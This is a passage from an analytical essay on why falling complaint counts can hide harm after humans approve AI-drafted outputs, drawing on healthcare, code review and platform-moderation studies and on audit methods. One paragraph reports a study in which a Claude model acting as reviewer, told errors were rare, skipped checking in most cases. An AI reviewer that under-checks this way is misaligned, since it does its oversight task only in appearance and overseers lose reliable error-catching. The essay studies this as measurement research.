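The table applies this to 1,000 drafts.

| Harmful drafts (h) | Catch rate (s) | Harmless drafts changed (r) | Approved unchanged (A) | Harmful outputs per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0 |
| 2% | one third | 0% | 99.3% | 13 |
| 2% | 0% | 10% | 90.2% | 20 |
| 30% | 90% | 0% | 73% | 30 |
| 30% | one third | 0% | 90% | 200 |

The reviewer in the third row misses every error. She looks more careful than the reviewer in the first row because she changes more drafts, but she only adjusts the wording. The last row has almost the same approval rate as the third but ten times as many harmful outputs.

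An approval rate does become evidence of poor review when it is higher than the share of drafts that are harmless. If 30% of drafts are harmful and reviewers approve 90% unchanged, at most 70 of every 100 drafts can be both harmless and unchanged. At least 20 of the 90 that reviewers approved must therefore be harmful, which means they missed at least two-thirds of the 30 harmful ones. In general,

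share of harmful drafts missed ≥ (A + h − 1) ÷ h

This minimum holds even if reviewers edit some drafts and leave the errors in. But when harm is rare, the manager needs a very accurate value for h. If reviewers approved 99.3% of drafts and h is 2%, they missed at least 65% of the harmful ones. If h is 0.7%, they could have caught every harmful draft with the same approval rate. She would learn more by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

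In the UC Davis pilot, physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, but in a separate batch of 960 notes they left only 14.9% completely unedited. So they evidently changed many drafts that had no errors. They may have read carefully or had strong preferences about wording, but they may still have missed some serious errors.

### Code review

Software projects keep public records of who reviewed each change, so researchers can at least tell whether a review took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI involvement. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it. If people review 72% of AI-written changes and catch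 half of the errors in those, human review catches 36% of the errors overall, though automated tests may find some of the others.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. As with a fall in user reports, this could mean that reviewers are finding less to criticise or that they are reading less closely. AI tools may also produce longer changes, which would lower the number of comments per line even if reviewers worked just as hard.

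An AI assistant doesn't necessarily help reviewers find the most serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more of the minor problems with these reviews than without them, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

Replacing the human reviewer with an AI system, as GitHub now allows for approvals, removes boredom, but the AI may still check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model on AI-drafted financial briefs, some with planted errors. The model could check figures by looking up lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The researchers also told the model the true error rate and let it decide how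 much to check. When the rate was 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases.

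## Why people may report less once an output has been approved

Reviewers miss some harmful drafts, which then reach people who could report them. Reports can fall because fewer harmful drafts get through, because recipients report a smaller share of them, or both. In the invented service, where reports fell by 84%, reviewers had caught 84% of harmful drafts if recipients still reported 10% of those they received, but only 20% if recipients reported 2%.

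### Four steps from an error to the log

A harmful output shows up in the manager's count only if the recipient notices the error, recognises it as something worth reporting and decides to report it, and the report then reaches the log that the manager counts. The reporting probability, q, is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

q = P(notice) × P(recognise) × P(decide) × P(log)

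Each chance applies only to cases that got through the step before. In the following invented example, approval lowers each chance by a fifth.

| Step | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient notices the error | 50% | 40% |
| Recipient recognises it as reportable harm | 80% | 64% |
| Recipient decides to report it | 50% | 40% |
| Report reaches the AI system's log | 50% | 40% |
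| All four steps (q) | 10% | 4.1% |

Together, these modest changes reduce reporting by a factor of 2.4. If each chance fell by 37%, reports would drop by 84% even if harm stayed the same. An experiment may therefore find that approval has little effect on one step even though it has a large effect on the whole chain. The effects can also offset each other, since approval could make people less likely to notice errors but more willing to report the ones they find.

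### Noticing the error

People have less reason to check a text if they think someone competent has already done so. Suppose a patient believes that 10% of AI-written replies contain a mistake and that doctors correct nine in ten of these before sending. She will expect one approved reply in 100 to be wrong. If doctors correct only a third of the mistakes, as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, one in 15 will be wrong. It is reasonable for her to check a reply less carefully when a doctor has approved it, but she will check too little because she overestimates how many mistakes doctors catch.

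*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a similar inference about fake news. Suppose a reader knows that fact-checkers attach warnings to false headlines, and she sees a headline without one. Nobody may have checked it, or somebody may have checked it and found nothing wrong. Because it may have passed a check, a rational reader will believe it more than she would if no headlines carried warnings.

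In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Some participants saw a notice on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. They rated the headlines without a notice, both true and false, about one point higher on a 100-point scale than participants who saw no notices. The notice was easy to overlook, so the second experiment stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture. Among its 1,568 participants, those who saw no stamps said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. Those who saw stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines said they would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The effect disappeared in a third group, where true headlines that had passed the check were stamped "TRUE", so a missing stamp meant that nobody had checked the headline.

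A false headline without a warning is a bit like a harmful draft that a reviewer has missed, because readers may assume that it passed a check. Readers of a signed message don't have to assume this, so sign-off could have a larger effect. Pennycook and colleagues did not test that, since they never put "TRUE" on a false headline. They did find a modest effect, with the proportion of false headlines that people would *not* share falling from 70.2% to 63.8%, or by about a tenth. If sign-off reduced how often people notice errors by the same fraction, that alone would lower q from 10% to about 9%.

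Approval may also remove a warning that readers would otherwise have seen. For example, the EU's exemption for reviewed text lets a publisher leave out the AI label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the effect in its title but describes it as limited in scope. Labels can also change how people see unlabeled content. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that came with those images, but more receptive to false claims that came with human-made images. Readers could likewise be more receptive to false claims in a reviewed AI article without a label if the articles around it have labels.

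Evidence from healthcare is mixed. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), 340 US patients chose between pairs of descriptions of an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. Patients were 15.5 percentage points more likely to pick a description as the one they trusted more when it included verification of the results by their own healthcare provider. Among patients aged 55 or older, the increase was 23.4 points. When patients rated one description at a time, the same information lowered the odds that they would want a second opinion by about a quarter. A second opinion is one way a patient discovers a mistake.

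By contrast, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human and an AI system together no more reliable than advice labelled as coming from an AI system alone. They rated both less reliable than advice labelled as coming from a human. About 1,050 people took part, and a second study found the same pattern.

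The two results are compatible if patients care what the human did. The label "Human + AI" doesn't indicate that anyone checked the advice, whereas patients in the study by Zhu and colleagues read that their own provider had verified the results. The notice at UC San Diego Health, which names a physician who "reviewed and edited" the message, is closer to what those patients read. If a hospital doesn't mention AI, patients will presumably treat the reply as human advice and trust it more than a chatbot's. But neither study planted errors to see whether people found them, so any effect on how often people notice errors is a guess based on how much they trust the advice.

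People notice errors in text that a clinician has signed. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three American health systems in 2017, well before AI scribes became common. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one visit note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. One patient found a dose that was wrong by a factor of ten, and another found the wrong eye listed for upcoming surgery. Others read about physical examinations that, as far as they knew, had never taken place. Fox and colleagues found the same kind of error in notes by AI scribes.

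Only 22% of the patients who received the survey responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Patients could also have been wrong about what counted as a mistake. Still, the differences between patients suggest that knowledge and practice help people find mistakes. Among respondents, 31% of those who worked in healthcare had found a mistake, compared with 19% of the others. The share was 27% among people who had read at least four notes and 10% among those who had read one, though people who read more notes also have more chances to find an error.

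All of these notes had a clinician's name on them, so the survey can't show whether patients would have spotted more mistakes in notes without one. Patients can also notice some errors, such as a note naming the wrong eye, more easily than others, such as outdated advice about vaccination.

### Recognising it as reportable harm

Someone who notices that something has gone wrong may not think of it as a harm to report. This often happens even among hospital staff, who have a reporting system and some training in using it.

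Reviewers for the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found 299 cases in which care harmed patients. They had examined the care of 770 people who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The inspector general's office then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these cases. According to its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals often had not recorded them, in many cases because they defined harm narrowly.

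Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals provided information on 266 of the harms. Their systems had missed 49% of these and captured 94 (35%), and the status of the other 16% was unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. For another 18%, recording that kind of event was not standard practice.

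Hospital staff often considered the missed harm a known complication or side effect, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Hospitals also said that 20% of the missed harms were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Similarly, a patient who follows bad advice in a message and feels worse a week later may blame her illness rather than the advice.

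The hospitals in this study were no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones, so a log with few serious incidents is not strong evidence that few occurred.

HHS OIG's earlier *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) allows a rough comparison over time. It estimated that staff had reported 14% of harms to patients who left hospital in October 2008. The actual frequency of harm barely changed between the two studies. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and about a quarter did in October 2018. The table shows how many entries 1,000 harms would produce at each capture rate.

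| Patients who left hospital in | Share of harms captured | Entries per 1,000 harms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 14% | 140 |
| October 2018, if hospitals missed all the unclear cases | 35% | 350 |
| October 2018, if hospitals captured all the unclear cases | 51% | 510 |

If the two studies are comparable, the same amount of harm would produce between 2.5 and 3.6 times as many entries as it did ten years earlier. Someone who saw only the entries might conclude that hospitals had become far more dangerous. If the capture rate had instead fallen by the same factor, entries would have dropped by 60% to 73%, and the hospitals would have looked much safer.

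The studies are not fully comparable, however. The 2012 report counted only incident reports, which staff write themselves. The 2025 report also counted other surveillance, and hospitals had found 54% of the 94 captured harms through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring. So staff may not have become any better at recognising harm. For a manager who watches a total, it makes little difference whether people changed their habits or the organisation changed what it counts, because both alter the ratio of reports to harm.

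The 2012 report also separates recognising a harm from deciding to report it. Hospital administrators said that staff did not perceive 62% of the harms as reportable. Staff did not report another 25%, although they commonly reported harms of that kind. So staff recognised about 38% of the harms as reportable and reported a little over a third of those.

These harms came from medical care in general, not from AI outputs, and the people who failed to report them were professionals rather than patients. A doctor's signature could make it harder for patients to recognize errors. If a chatbot tells a patient to take twice her usual dose, she may well think it has malfunctioned. If the same advice arrives under her doctor's name, she may notice the change but assume that the doctor decided to increase the dose. None of the label experiments tested this, although it would be easy to test by showing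 people the same mistake with and without a doctor's name.

### Deciding to report

Many people who find an error tell nobody. *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* reports that, in a national survey of Swedish patients with online access to their records, about 42% of those who had noticed an error or omission did nothing about it. The figure was almost the same for patients in mental healthcare (41%), though they considered the errors more important than other patients did.

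How often people act on an error varies with who finds it. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, a review of research on young people's records, cites a survey in which 64% of adolescents did not act on an error they found. In another study it covers, 56% of parents who found an error in their child's record reported it to the healthcare provider.

These figures come from records that clinicians were responsible for, so they give an idea of how often people act on errors in signed text. They don't measure how much sign-off changes this, because no group in these surveys looked at unsigned AI text. But there are reasons to expect sign-off to make a difference.

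One reason people may report less is that complaining may seem pointless. A patient who complains about an unchecked AI reply is telling the hospital something it doesn't know. But if a doctor approved the reply, she is asking the hospital to accept that its doctor was wrong, and the same doctor may read her complaint. Members of Facebook groups similarly report posts to the leaders who approved them.

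Hospital staff have similar doubts. *Medical errors*, a survey at a hospital in Kuwait, found that 54.7% of staff said they did not report errors. They blamed organisational culture (56.5%), lack of knowledge (47.6%) and complicated forms (38.1%). Some were discouraged because they never saw a result, and others feared blame or legal action. Sign-off could add to these fears, because a nurse who reports a mistake in an AI summary after a doctor has signed it is reporting a colleague as well as the software. A doctor who finds a mistake in a summary she signed has to report her own oversight.

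A change in trust can quickly change people's willingness to report. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025) compared calls to 911, the US emergency number, with gunshots that microphones detected automatically in 13 American cities. In the weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, detected gunshots more than doubled but calls that went to the police fell by nearly 25%, so the cities would have seemed safer to anyone who looked only at the calls.

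The number of calls to the police per gunshot fell by about half. Because this ratio counts all calls, it would fall if gunfire doubled and other crime stayed the same, even if residents reported everything as before. But more gunfire can't explain why the number of calls dropped. Ang and colleagues also looked at calls specifically about gunshots, which rose during the first four weeks of protests and then fell quickly, and again found a drop in reporting of nearly half. Police response times hardly changed, so slower service is an unlikely explanation. In a national survey, crime victims also became more likely to say they hadn't reported the crime because they mistrusted the police or feared harassment.

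Reporting had still not clearly recovered by April 2021, when a jury convicted the officer. The police killing of Michael Brown in 2014 had a similar effect in the cities whose data went back that far, but killings that received less publicity did not.

Gunfire is very different from a wrong dose in a patient message, and approval normally gives people more reason to trust an organisation, not less. But patients who trust the text read it less critically and report fewer errors, while patients who trust the hospital to take complaints seriously are more likely to make them. Approval could increase both kinds of trust, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger. The worst case would be a scandal in which patients learned that doctors had been approving replies without reading them, because patients would then have good reason to look for errors but perhaps little faith that the hospital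 would do anything about them.

People also report less when reporting takes more effort, and the organisation controls much of that effort. In October 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents about complaints of hate speech. In 2019, Facebook was spending $104 million a year on reviewing suspected hate speech, and a manager proposed "cost controls". According to the extracts on Slashdot, the company then added "friction", or extra steps, to its reporting process, which sharply reduced the number of complaints. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of the same article, adds that the company also cut the time human reviewers spent on complaints. The changes made the company's AI look more successful in its public statistics.

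Suppose a company publishes the share of removed posts that its software found before any user complained. If the software finds 90 posts and complaints lead to the removal of another 10, the share is 90%. If extra steps in the complaint form halve the complaints, and they lead to only 5 removals, the share rises to about 95%, even though the software has not improved and five more harmful posts remain on the site.

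Facebook told the newspaper that it had since removed some of the obstacles to complaining. In its public reply, Facebook (2021) argued that the best measure was how often people saw hate speech, which had dropped by almost half to 5 of every 10,000 views. Harm may therefore have fallen, as the company said, but the drop in complaints was not evidence of this because the company had made complaining harder.

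Human sign-off can make problems harder to report without anyone intending it. Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button under each answer, so a user can object with one click. If a patient gets the same text as a signed letter or a message from a doctor, there may be no button. The patient then has to write back, phone the clinic or find the complaints form, and probably won't bother over a minor doubt.

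### Getting the report into the right log

An organisation can receive a complaint about an AI output without counting it as a complaint about AI. If an unsupervised chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, she complains about the chatbot, but if her doctor approved the same reply, she complains about her doctor. The complaints office may then file the case under prescribing errors or staff conduct, because both the patient and the person filing it may not know that an AI system wrote the draft.

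This could explain the entire drop in the hospital director's example, where monthly complaints fell from forty to twenty after clinicians began approving replies. If half of the forty complaints now went into files about individual clinicians, her AI log would contain only twenty, even though patients suffered the same harm and complained just as often.

*Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* shows how an error in a text can turn into a complaint about a person. Researchers analysed 1,655 comments that patients had written on their own records. About 36% pointed out errors, omissions or other disagreements with the record, and 24% contained complaints, some about rude doctors or what patients saw as lies in the notes. Comments saying that something in the record had never happened tended to go together with complaints. A patient who reads about an examination she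 never had may conclude that her doctor lied. If an AI scribe invented the examination and the doctor missed the error, her complaint will probably not mention the scribe.

Some reports never enter any log. A patient may mention an error to her doctor at her next appointment. If the doctor apologises and corrects the record, the patient has what she wanted, but the hospital's count doesn't change unless the doctor also files a report. This may be more common with signed text because the patient knows which doctor to talk to.

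Reports can also get lost between one system and the next. In the 2012 study, HHS OIG found that the staff responsible for patient safety could not access information about a quarter of the reported harms. In the later study, hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 harms they had captured to federal or state authorities but reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and sent residents to hospital, according to a 2025 report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. An authority that monitors AI tools through such reports would learn about only some of the harms that hospitals and nursing homes already know about.

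Misfiled complaints are probably the easiest missing reports to recover. If a hospital keeps a list of the messages that began as AI drafts, it can check every complaint against the list, whatever the complaint's stated subject. It would have to do the same for the period before approval was introduced, or the change in method would distort the comparison. The check would not recover complaints that patients made only in conversation.

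### When approval leads to more reports

Approval can also make people more likely to report. A patient who knows which doctor signed a message can ask that doctor about it, and the doctor, having taken responsibility for the text, has a reason to answer. An organisation that introduces sign-off may also start telling people how to report mistakes.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, studied notices of this kind on news articles. Participants read some articles without a notice. One group then read articles with a one-line notice that AI had helped produce them. The other group saw a longer notice that described what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an email address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see the source behind it. They did so for about 31% of articles without a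 notice, 42% with the short notice and 46% with the long one.

So in this experiment, people who read that a human had checked the article did not become less careful. The comparison with the short notice is more informative, because both notices mentioned AI and only the long one mentioned human review. But the evidence is limited. The analysis covered 34 people, after Prajod and colleagues excluded six who had not noticed or read a notice. Everyone read the articles without a notice first, so some may have checked more sources later because they were used to the tokens. Participants also cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. And the study measured whether people looked at sources, not whether they found or reported errors.

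The 1,655 comments that patients wrote on their records are more direct evidence that an easy channel can increase reporting. Some of these patients might otherwise have phoned the clinic, but many would presumably have said nothing. If a hospital added a similar comment box when it introduced sign-off, reports could rise even if clinicians were catching most of the errors. Reports could also rise if a hospital thanked staff for reporting mistakes and did not punish them, because this would remove several of the obstacles that staff in Kuwait described.

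An increase in the reporting probability, q, can hide a real reduction in harm. In the invented service, reviewers who catch 60% of harmful drafts reduce harmful replies from 200 to 80 a month. If the new signature and an easy reporting form raise q from 10% to 25%, the manager will receive 20 justified reports a month, the same number as before. She may conclude that approval wasted doctors' time and end it. Harmful replies would then return to 200 a month, but if she also removed the reporting form and q fell back to 10%, she would still receive 20 justified reports a month.

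### The missing study of complaints under sign-off

None of these studies tracked complaints about AI outputs before and after an organisation introduced human sign-off while also counting harm independently. A study that did both could measure the change in q directly. The Facebook study comes closest because it tracked user reports through a real change in approval rules, but it had no independent count of harmful posts, and the posts did not come from an AI system. The gunshot study had an independent count but no approval step.

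A manager who needs a value for b, the largest factor by which reporting may have fallen, will therefore find no published figure that fits her case. The nearest measurements suggest that she should not choose a value close to 1 without evidence of her own. Reporting to the police fell by about half within months, a factor of 2, and the share of harms that hospitals captured differed by a factor of at least 2.5 between two studies ten years apart. If b is 2.5, the invented service's 84% fall in justified reports would still mean that harm fell by at least 60%, leaving chance aside, but the hospital director's 50% fall would be compatible with a 25% increase in harm.

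## Ways to measure harm without relying on the number of reports

The manager of the invented service can get only the product of the harm rate and the reporting probability from the complaints log, so she has to measure one of them separately. If she finds out how many harmful replies went out, she can divide the number of justified reports by that number to get the reporting probability. She can also measure the catch rate and multiply the number of harmful drafts by the share that reviewers miss to estimate how many harmful replies went out.

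### Random audits

The most direct method is to audit a random sample of released outputs. Assessors who had no part in approving the outputs read the sample, and the share they judge harmful is an estimate of h, the harm rate of all released outputs.

The assessors shouldn't know which replies a clinician approved. A doctor who sees a colleague's signature may judge the text more leniently, while one who thinks approval wastes time may look harder for mistakes. The service can remove signatures and dates, mix replies from before and after approval began, and have the same people judge them all in the same few weeks. If it kept its old messages, it can do this even if it hadn't planned an audit beforehand.

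Assessors also need the patient's message and chart to see what a reply leaves out. For an AI scribe's note, they would need the recording, which the organisation may have deleted. Scripting the consultation can avoid this problem, because assessors then know what the patient said. Sorin and Klang cite a study by Reddy and colleagues that used five standardised consultations and found that human notes scored higher than notes from 11 AI scribes for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. This kind of test measures only the tools, so a hospital would have to have its own clinicians review the notes to learn anything about sign-off.

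Assessors make mistakes too. Suppose the true harm rate falls from 2% to 0.8%, a 60% drop. Assessors who miss a quarter of the harmful replies in both periods will find 1.5% and 0.6%, still a 60% drop. Assessors who find every harmful reply but also wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful will find about 3.0% and 1.8%, a drop of only 40%. A second assessor can remove most of these false alarms by rechecking the few replies that the first one marked as harmful. Missed errors matter more if clinicians stop the glaring errors and let the subtle ones through, because assessors may then miss a larger share of the remaining errors, which would make the audit exaggerate the improvement.

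If assessors find during an audit that a patient received the wrong dose, somebody has to tell her. She may then complain, so the manager should count the reports for the audited replies before anyone contacts the patients.

### How many replies to read

Small audits that find no harmful replies are easy to over-interpret. If the harm rate is h, the chance that n random replies include no harmful one is (1 − h)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so when n replies contain no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

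An assessor who reads 100 replies and finds none harmful can conclude only that the rate of harmful replies is probably below 3%, so it could still be the 2% it was before approval was introduced. If 300 replies are all harmless, the limit drops to 1%, which is 100 harmful replies a month.

Comparing two periods takes more reading. If assessors read n replies from each period, and the true harm rates are h₀ and h₁, the difference between the two shares they find has a standard error of

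SE = √{[h₀(1 − h₀) + h₁(1 − h₁)] ÷ n}

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance will push the observed difference above or below the true one. For it to pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting h₀ − h₁ equal to 2.8 × SE and solving for n gives

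n = 2.8² × [h₀(1 − h₀) + h₁(1 − h₁)] ÷ (h₀ − h₁)²

For rates of 2% and 0.8%, this is 7.84 × 0.0275 ÷ 0.000144, or about 1,500 replies from each period. The assessors would expect to find about 30 harmful replies in the sample from before approval began and 12 in the sample from after. The table gives the numbers for other catch rates, along with the assessors' time at five minutes a reply.

| Catch rate | Harm rate after approval | Replies to read per period | Hours for both periods |
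|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.32% | 630 | 105 |
| 60% | 0.8% | 1,500 | 250 |
| 40% | 1.2% | 3,850 | 640 |
| 20% | 1.6% | 17,300 | 2,900 |

One doctor can thus confirm a large improvement with a few weeks of auditing, but confirming the smallest improvement in the table would require more replies than the service sends in a month.

The same audit shows how often recipients report harmful replies. If 12 of 1,500 approved replies are harmful, the harm rate is 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 1.4%. If the log contains 38 justified reports for a year's 120,000 replies, recipients reported about 4% of the harmful ones. Given the interval for the harm rate, the share reported could be between 2% and 8%.

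A language model could label every reply for much less money, but false alarms are a serious problem when harm is rare. If 0.8% of replies are harmful, a model that flags 70% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones would flag about 254 of the 10,000 replies, and 198 of those would be harmless. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Pinterest uses, recovers the 0.8% if the false-alarm rate is exactly 2%. If the correction assumes 2% but the true rate is 2.2%, the corrected estimate is 1.1%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 19,000 expert judgements, far more than an ordinary audit.

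The model is more useful for deciding what the experts should read. They could judge all 254 flagged replies and a random 440 of the rest, then weight the two groups by size. That would give about the same standard error as judging 1,500 replies drawn at random. But the experts would expect to find only one harmful reply among the 440 unflagged ones, so finding none or three would change the estimate a lot.

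### CNET's review of its AI-written articles

In January 2023, the technology website CNET reviewed AI-written articles that its editors had already approved. It had published 78 of them since November, up to 12 in a day (Fogden, 2023, *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles*). CNET said an editor had reviewed, fact-checked and edited each draft before publication, but one published article still contained a mistake about compound interest.

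CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* says that the news site Futurism reported that CNET was using AI without drawing attention to it, and later found errors in one article. In response, CNET paused the tool and checked all of its AI-written articles. It corrected 41 of the 77 articles in its final count, or 53%, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that a "small number" needed substantial correction. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* reports that the lesser faults included incomplete company names, transposed numbers and inaccurate wording.

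CNET checked every article, so the 53% figure has no sampling error. But it includes articles with any correction, and most of the corrections were minor. The rate of serious error would be 6% if five articles needed substantial correction and 13% if ten did. The reviewers also worked for the organisation that had approved the articles, and they knew that journalists were watching. That could have made them stricter than usual, or more inclined to call an error minor.

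Some of these articles had been online for about two months, so readers had time to find the mistakes. But the check that led to 41 corrections began only after one article was publicised. The review doesn't show how many errors the editors had removed before publication, because nobody published the original drafts.

### Planting errors among the drafts

An organisation can measure the catch rate, s, by adding deliberate errors to some drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct or reject. This avoids having to search for the errors afterwards, but someone has to write convincing ones. Biro and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, in which four of the 18 drafts were faulty.

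In a live service, the software must stop every seeded draft after the reviewer handles it, even if she approved it, and the patient must get a sound reply without much delay. If that safeguard fails, the hospital sends a patient a deliberate error. Messages from invented patients avoid this danger, but a clinician may wonder why she has never met the patient, and will read more carefully once she suspects a test.

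Suppose the invented service seeds 50 errors in a month and reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If 200 of the month's real drafts are harmful, about 55 to 108 of them get through. The figure of 200 has to come from a separate source, such as an audit of drafts.

That calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of glaring errors and 10% of subtle ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 50%. If a fifth of the real errors are glaring, the true rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The service can reduce this problem by seeding errors that an audit found, or by measuring each kind separately and weighting the results by how common each kind is among real errors. The seeded errors should include omissions, which the service can easily create by deleting a sentence.

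Seeding too many errors would make the test overstate how well reviewers normally do, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Fifty seeded errors among 10,000 drafts raise the share of faulty drafts from 2% to about 2.5%, which reviewers will hardly notice, but 1,000 would raise it to about one in nine. Seeding might also help reviewers catch more errors while it lasted. That would be a good reason to continue it, but the results would then be a poor estimate of what reviewers caught before.

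### Repeat reports about the same harm

When several people can report the same harm, researchers can sometimes use the speed of repeat reports to estimate how likely people are to report it. For example, once a city learns of a fallen tree from the first report, it can measure how quickly other people report the same tree.

Liu and colleagues turned this into an estimate of λ, the rate at which reports arrive about a problem that is still there:

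λ = number of later reports ÷ total observation time after the first report

The first report doesn't count, because every problem in the data has one. Including it would make even rarely reported problems look well reported. In New York, observation ended when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after 100 days, whichever came first.

The invented service also publishes AI-drafted health pages. Three wrong pages stay online for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first complaint, and receive two, no and one further complaints. That is three complaints in 60 days, or 0.05 a day, so the first complaint about an error takes 20 days on average. If harmful pages normally stay online for 30 days, the chance that anyone complains in that time is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 30), or 78%. If the rate fell to 0.02 a day once people began approving pages before release, the chance would be 45%, and the service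 would know that a harmful page's chance of being reported had fallen by a factor of 1.7.

The method needs people to report independently of one another and at a steady rate. The end of the observation period may depend on how many reports have already arrived, as when a city inspects a tree sooner because several people have reported it. But an analyst can't always end the period just before the second report, because then there would never be any later reports to count.

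Liu and colleagues found the threefold difference between downtown Manhattan and Queens by applying this method to 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The gap was about twofold when averaged over whole boroughs. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root, sewer and pavement problems, it took 111 and 221 days. Neighbourhoods where people reported quickly had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems per tree, so a simple count would have been a poor guide to how readily people reported.

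The simple formula also ignores some differences between problems. The researchers had to allow separately for cases that drew no further reports, and they estimated the probability of this at 66%. A kind of error that no reader ever notices is even harder to account for, because it never gets a first report and so doesn't enter the data.

The method can't work for an AI-drafted reply to one patient, because nobody else can send an independent second complaint. If the patient writes twice, her second message only shows that she is persistent, and if her daughter also writes, the two have probably talked. Liu and colleagues exclude private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, for a similar reason. If the formula were applied to these replies, it would usually give a reporting rate of zero, which would imply that no harm is ever reported even though the log contains reports of harm.

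Correcting errors quickly also makes it harder to observe repeat complaints. If a service corrects a health page within an hour of the first complaint, users have almost no time to make a second. Forty harmful pages would provide at most 40 hours of observation in total, and it would be wrong to leave errors online longer just to collect data.

### Comparing two lists of harms

Liu and colleagues took their idea from methods for estimating how many species remain unseen. A related method, capture–recapture, does work for outputs with one reader, as long as the service has two separate ways of finding out about harm.

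Suppose that patients' complaints identify n₁ harmful replies and that pharmacists, who check patients' medicines for other reasons, identify n₂. The two lists have m replies in common. If the lists are independent, patients complained about the same share of the pharmacists' cases as of all harmful replies. So m/n₂ equals n₁/H, where H is the unknown total, and

H = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In a year with a 60% catch rate, the invented service sends 960 harmful replies. Patients complain about 38 and pharmacists notice 240, with 10 on both lists. The estimated total is 38 × 240 ÷ 10 = 912, close to the true 960. The estimated probability that a patient reports a harmful reply is 10 ÷ 240, or about 4%. Because only 10 replies are on both lists, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, roughly 600 to 1,600, but all of it is well below the 2,400 harmful replies that the service would send in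 a year without approval.

The lists are unlikely to be independent, because an error that is obvious to a patient is often obvious to a pharmacist. Suppose 240 of the 960 harmful replies contain glaring errors. Patients report 13% of these and pharmacists notice 70%. Of the 720 replies with subtle errors, patients report 1% and pharmacists notice 10%. The lists are as long as before, but they now have about 23 replies in common:

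240 × 0.13 × 0.70 + 720 × 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 22.6

The estimated total drops to about 410, less than half the real number, and the estimated reporting probability rises to 9%. So when two sources detect the same kinds of error, capture–recapture makes a service look safer than it is. Estimating each kind separately would help, but the subtle errors produce less than one match a year, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

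The estimate can also be too high. A patient who tells her pharmacist about a mistake may feel she has dealt with it and not complain to the hospital. If that reduced the overlap from 10 to 5, the estimate would double to about 1,800. Failing to match two records of the same reply also raises the estimate, so every reply needs an identifier that both sources record.

### Asking the recipients

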